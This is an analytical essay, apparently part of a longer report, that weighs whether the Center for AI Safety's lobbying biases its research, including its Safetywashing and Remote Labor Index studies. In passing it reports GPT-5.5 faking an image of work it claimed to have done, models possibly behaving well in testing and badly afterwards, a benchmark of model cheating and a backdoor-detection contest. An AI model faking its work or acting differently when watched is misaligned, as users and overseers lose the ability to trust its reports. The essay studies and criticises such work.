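Researchers who study the present harms of AI object mainly to the Center's choice of subject. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan answered its extinction statement the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, and that institutions able to deal with today's harms would also be the best preparation for later ones. This criticism would apply even if the Center's studies had no flaws. The Center gives researchers free computing,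 a textbook, workshops and prizes, and a doctoral student who takes them up has less time to study discrimination or surveillance. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, made a related complaint about the movement as a whole, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarised the field while the effects of AI on civil rights needed more attention.

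When the statement appeared, Hendrycks replied to such criticism by writing that society can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. This answer works well for a government, which can fund both kinds of work, but less well for a charity with a limited staff, which has to leave most subjects out.

Some people who share the Center's fears worry about its language. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can lead developers to neglect safety, even if no race is under way. They were writing about such rhetoric in general, four years before the Center existed, but their warning fits an organisation whose director compares chips to enriched uranium and whose lobbying arm promises American leadership. Officials who focus on the threat from China may forget the advice about restraint.

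Hendrycks's defence is that "Superintelligence Strategy" opposes a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, and he told podcast interviewers that he wanted to steer competition towards safer areas. This defence is convincing for the paper but much weaker for the Action Fund's chip campaign, which kept the paper's appeal to rivalry with China but dropped its argument for holding back.

### What studies of bias have found in other fields

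Medicine has the best evidence on how sponsors affect research. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled comparisons of drug and device studies. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Yet they did no worse on standard quality checks, and somewhat better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Their conclusions matched their results less often. Sponsors can apparently get much of what they want through the choice of question, comparison and wording, without sloppy experiments.

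The effect can be far larger when authors summarise other people's research. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 39 that found it harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry.

The Center sells no product, so a closer parallel is "white hat bias", Mark Cope and David Allison's term for distortion in the service of a good cause. In a 2010 article of that name, they looked at how later papers cited two trials on sugary drinks and weight, and found that most overstated the evidence against the drinks. Allison had taken money from food and drink companies, so he had a reason to look for bias against the drinks. None of these studies covered AI research, and the effect of conviction is harder to measure than the effect of money. Still, they are a reason to look hardest at the Center's choice of questions and at its summaries.

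### Topics: the agenda of 2021

The best evidence that politics did not choose the Center's original subjects is a paper from before the Center existed. Hendrycks published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in September 2021 with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. It is a list of research problems for machine-learning specialists, in four groups:

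- robustness, or making systems withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks
- monitoring, which includes detecting unexpected behaviour and functions that someone has hidden in a model
- alignment, or getting systems to pursue the goals people intend
- systemic safety, which includes using AI to defend computer networks and to help leaders make better forecasts

The Center's early work follows this list closely. For example, its 2022 contest to find hidden backdoors in neural networks took its subject from the section on monitoring. At that time, the Action Fund did not exist and SB 1047 had not been introduced.

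The Center later added three subjects that were not on the list, all of interest to lawmakers: tests of AI models on biological weapons, measures of how many jobs AI can do, and deterrence between states. In March 2024, a month after Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Center and Scale AI led the release of WMDP, a benchmark of more than 3,600 questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The abstract opens with President Biden's executive order on AI, which had named the same dangers, as had SB 1047.

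A test of that size takes months to build, so the work must have begun before the bill was public. The executive order is a more likely influence. Officials wanted to know whether AI could help attackers, and researchers set out to measure it. Politics affected the choice of topic, but in the way a health ministry's worry about a new virus affects what virologists study. The 2024 grant for research relevant to export controls is a more direct case, since the idea seems to have come from Jaan Tallinn's advisers.

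### Design and results: "Safetywashing"

In July 2024, with SB 1047 before the California Assembly, the Center published a study that could have embarrassed supporters of mandatory safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measure how capable a model is. If so, a company can raise its "safety" scores by training a larger model, then advertise progress on safety without having worked on it.

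The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation and gave each model one capability score, from 4.85 for one of the strongest models down to −7.56 for a very small one. Finally, they measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on a safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean identical rankings, and one near zero would mean no relation.

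MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are both common tests of "alignment" with human preferences. MT-Bench scores how well a model answers in conversation, and its scores had a correlation of 78.7 per cent with capability. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote for the better of two answers, and the correlation was 62.1 per cent. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 per cent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that are meant to test much the same thing. They also tested ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, two benchmarks that Hendrycks had helped to create, and found that ETHICS scores closely followed general capability.

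A group that wanted only arguments for regulation had little reason to publish this study. An opponent of SB 1047 could have cited it to argue that nobody yet knows how to measure safety. The study also criticised AI companies for treating work on human preferences as safety research.

The study does have a scientific agenda. Hendrycks has long favoured safety research with measurable goals over philosophical argument about alignment, and Ren and colleagues define AI safety in a way that favours such research. They list three intuitive arguments for working on alignment and three against it under the heading "dubious", and conclude that many of the distinctions people draw are "distinctions without a difference". Two tests of which answers people like are a narrow basis for that conclusion. Neither would detect a model that behaved well during testing and badly afterwards, the sort of failure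 many alignment researchers fear.

Ren and colleagues also overstate one result. They call the correlations for both preference tests, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, high "even by the standards of capabilities metrics". But Chatbot Arena's correlation was 62.1 per cent, below the 67.5 per cent average for ordinary capability tests. With only 26 models, the true figure for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent, a range that extends below the paper's 40 per cent cut-off for a low correlation. The claim is better supported for MT-Bench.

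### Design and results: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test of the charge, because the Center published a very low score even though a high one could have brought it attention. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI agents can finish real freelance jobs without help. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work, at an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding those they couldn't use, they had 240, including animations, architectural plans, jewellery designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

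An agent receives the client's instructions and files. People then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. The best agent in October 2025 reached 2.5 per cent, or six projects out of 240.

OpenAI, which sells AI, had recently published its own benchmark of paid work, GDPval, on which leading models came close to human experts. The Center, a charity that warns of extinction from AI, reported that AI failed almost every time, and Mazeika and colleagues wrote in the abstract that agents "perform near the floor". Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes much of the gap to the tasks. OpenAI's were self-contained and described in detail, whereas freelance clients often leave a lot unsaid.

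The scores did not stay low:

| Model | Published automation rate | Approximate projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's published comparisons, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). The others are in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier issue of the Center's newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1 per cent. The score may have changed only because the total did, since 37 of the Center's 230 private projects is 16.1 per cent and 38 of all 240 projects is 15.8 per cent.

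One decision in the July update is probably the best evidence that the Center doesn't distort its results. Because human grading is slow and expensive, its researchers built an AI judge and tuned it until it matched human graders on earlier models. On newer models, the judge was far too lenient. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while human graders had passed 6.25 and 8.33 per cent respectively. The Center could have used the cheaper method and announced scores two to three times as high, but it kept the human graders and explained what had gone wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled, and a judge would have caught this only by opening the 3D file.

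The design has weaknesses, but not all of them make AI seem more alarming. Graders know which work is the professional's, so a prejudice against AI could lower its scores. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed more than 94 per cent of the time, but that may be weak evidence of reliable grading. Two graders who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time, because both would nearly always say no. The researchers also left out work that requires talking to people or waiting for results, and covered 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Those omissions probably make AI look better than it would in a real job.

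### Presentation: headlines and their data

The July update also counts against the Center, because its wording overstates its results. The title announces an increase in "digital labor automation", but the researchers measured success on a fixed set of projects, not how much work employers had automated. The Center for AI Safety added that the trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". Five months earlier, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, had concluded that the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks were too self-contained to show that. They expected higher scores to go with more useful AI, but not to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

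The comparison over time is also less direct than the title suggests. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety used better software to run the agents, allowed up to 24 hours a project, and added a second AI that criticised the first one's work until it improved. It gave most models a budget of $50 a project and Fable 5 $150, because Fable costs more to run. These are sensible ways to find out what a model can do, but an unknown part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent came from the new set-up rather than the models. The Center disclosed the changes further down the page.

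It also wrote that the best score had "more than quadrupled in under eight months". By its own figures, Fable 5 scored 3.8 times as much as the previous leader and 6.3 times as much as the best agent at the launch. The first ratio falls short of the claim, and the second would have supported a stronger one. The jump to 41.3 per cent in November still makes the general claim of rapid progress look right.

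A forecasting program caused the Center more serious trouble. In September 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, Hendrycks and three colleagues released the report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Their system searched the news and estimated the chance of future events. On 177 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it did as well as the crowd of human forecasters, with 87.7 per cent accuracy to the crowd's 87.0 per cent.

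Danny Halawi, who had built his own forecasting system, ran the Center's code on 324 newer questions. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. The Center's system scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The forecasting company FutureSearch also criticised the claim, partly because a search for old news can turn up articles written after the event, which could make the system look more accurate than it is.

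The headline claimed more than the data supported, and it made AI look more powerful than it was at the time. But pride in an invention explains the mistake better than politics does. The Center presented the program as a tool for making better decisions, which Hendrycks had listed as a research goal in 2021, and the program had no evident use in the fight over the bill.

A study from February 2025 fits the charge more closely. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center and elsewhere repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and inferred from the choices what the models seemed to value. They reported that larger models had more consistent preferences, and that some appeared to value human lives differently depending on nationality. These alarming results spread widely. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell re-examined them later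 that year in *Randomness, Not Representation*, and found that much of the pattern depended on forcing the model to choose. Using forced choices was defensible, since they are common in psychology, but it helped produce a striking result.

Some of the Center's errors would also have made AI look less capable. The Center and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for science, estimated in July 2025 that 29 per cent of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research. Wrong answers in the key usually lower a good model's score. The exam's name, however, may make AI seem more capable. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that the organisers had first called it "Humanity's Last Stand" and dropped that as too dramatic.

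The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* also mixes research with persuasion, often in the same email. Hendrycks is named as an author on every recent issue. In autumn 2026 the newsletter covered a new benchmark of models' tendency to cheat, an election that favoured candidates who support AI regulation, and an attack on Anthropic that the Center had organised.

### Donors and companies

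In the summer of 2024, *Pirate Wires*, a technology publication, reported that Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan, a new company that tests AI systems for security flaws and might have gained customers from SB 1047. He gave up his shares and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. That ended the financial conflict, but he had held the stake while the Action Fund lobbied for the bill.

A broader suspicion is that AI safety groups serve Anthropic. Political groups backed by Meta and by figures at OpenAI say that "doomers" promote rules that would favour the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The same article names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as early investors in Anthropic. The connection deserves checking because Tallinn funds both the Center and the Action Fund, and Moskovitz was the main backer of Open Philanthropy, the Center's early funder.

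The Center's actions in November 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that it protects Anthropic for the sake of its donor Tallinn. On the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, a public letter called *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while quietly weakening its safety pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the Center led the effort and that more than 1,000 people signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos, neither of whom usually sides with AI safety groups. If Tallinn still held shares, the Center was attacking its own donor's investment at an especially damaging time. The letter also runs counter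 to former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint that many people in the AI safety movement are too cosy with AI companies.

The Center has ties to Anthropic's rivals, so a sceptic could instead argue that it serves them. Hendrycks has advised both xAI and Scale AI, for a symbolic salary of one dollar a year from each. The Center's president, Devin Kim, came from xAI, and one of xAI's co-founders signed the statement. Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, whose staff run the human grading for the Remote Labor Index. But Anthropic's models keep coming top of the Index, and the Center gave one of them three times the usual budget so that it could finish its work, which would be odd if these ties were influencing the research.

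The Center was less than candid in announcing the letter. The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that the Center "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, the Center told subscribers in its newsletter that the Center had led it. Both statements can be literally true, but a journalist who saw only the press release would have thought the idea came from someone else. The letter contained no new research, so this is evidence about the Center's publicity, not its science.

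### Safeguards

The Center uses several of the usual protections against bias, though unevenly. Ren and colleagues released their code, so anyone who doubts the correlations can recalculate them, and the NeurIPS conference accepted the study after peer review. The Remote Labor Index is harder to check. Mazeika and colleagues published the grading software but only ten of the 240 projects. They had a good reason to withhold the rest, which was to keep AI companies from training their models on them, but outsiders have to trust the scores as a result.

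Co-authors can also restrain a research group if they are independent of it. "Safetywashing" lists five universities, but nine of its twelve authors gave the Center as an affiliation, including several who also listed a university. Everyone who wrote the Index paper was working for the Center or Scale AI at the time. The 2021 agenda had a more independent group of authors than either paper, with members from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley.

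Neither the forecasting report nor the July update was peer reviewed, because the Center published both itself. Reviewers, in any case, check whether a method answers the question and seldom ask why the authors chose that question. Disclosure would help more with that, but it is the Center's weakest safeguard. The author lists of both papers give Hendrycks's affiliation as the Center and don't mention the Action Fund. Medical journals routinely ask authors about roles in organisations that lobby on the subject of a study. A sentence about the Action Fund in each paper would be easy to add and would spare the Center some suspicion.

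### Bias or a shared belief?

Hendrycks thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who believes that will want to study the danger and to pass laws against it, so research and lobbying can match without either determining the other. Doctors who study lung cancer often campaign against smoking, and few people conclude that their studies are unsound. The order of events fits this explanation, since Hendrycks was publishing on AI safety at least two years before he had a lobbying organisation.

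In 2025 the Action Fund turned from restraining American AI companies to stopping chip smuggling to China. If lobbying needs governed the Center's research, its technical work should have turned the same way, but it mostly didn't. Its studies that year covered virology skills, honesty, model preferences and freelance work, none of which helps to pass the Chip Security Act. The Center's policy writing, however, was closer to the lobbying. "Superintelligence Strategy" and the Action Fund's campaign used much the same language about national security within months of each other.

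It is harder to tell whether political aims shaped the Remote Labor Index. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, below job losses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An organisation that wanted more people to care about AI would therefore have a reason to study jobs. The Index's researchers could equally have chosen the subject because it matters, and the published record doesn't show which motive they had.

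Sincere beliefs can distort research too. People who expect AI to be dangerous will probably look harder for mistakes in a reassuring result than in a frightening one, and they tend to hire colleagues who expect the same. Being open about money does little to correct this bias. Working with opponents, as some psychologists do, would help more. The Center could ask a critic such as Narayanan to help design its next test of dangerous abilities, and both sides could write down beforehand which scores would change their minds.
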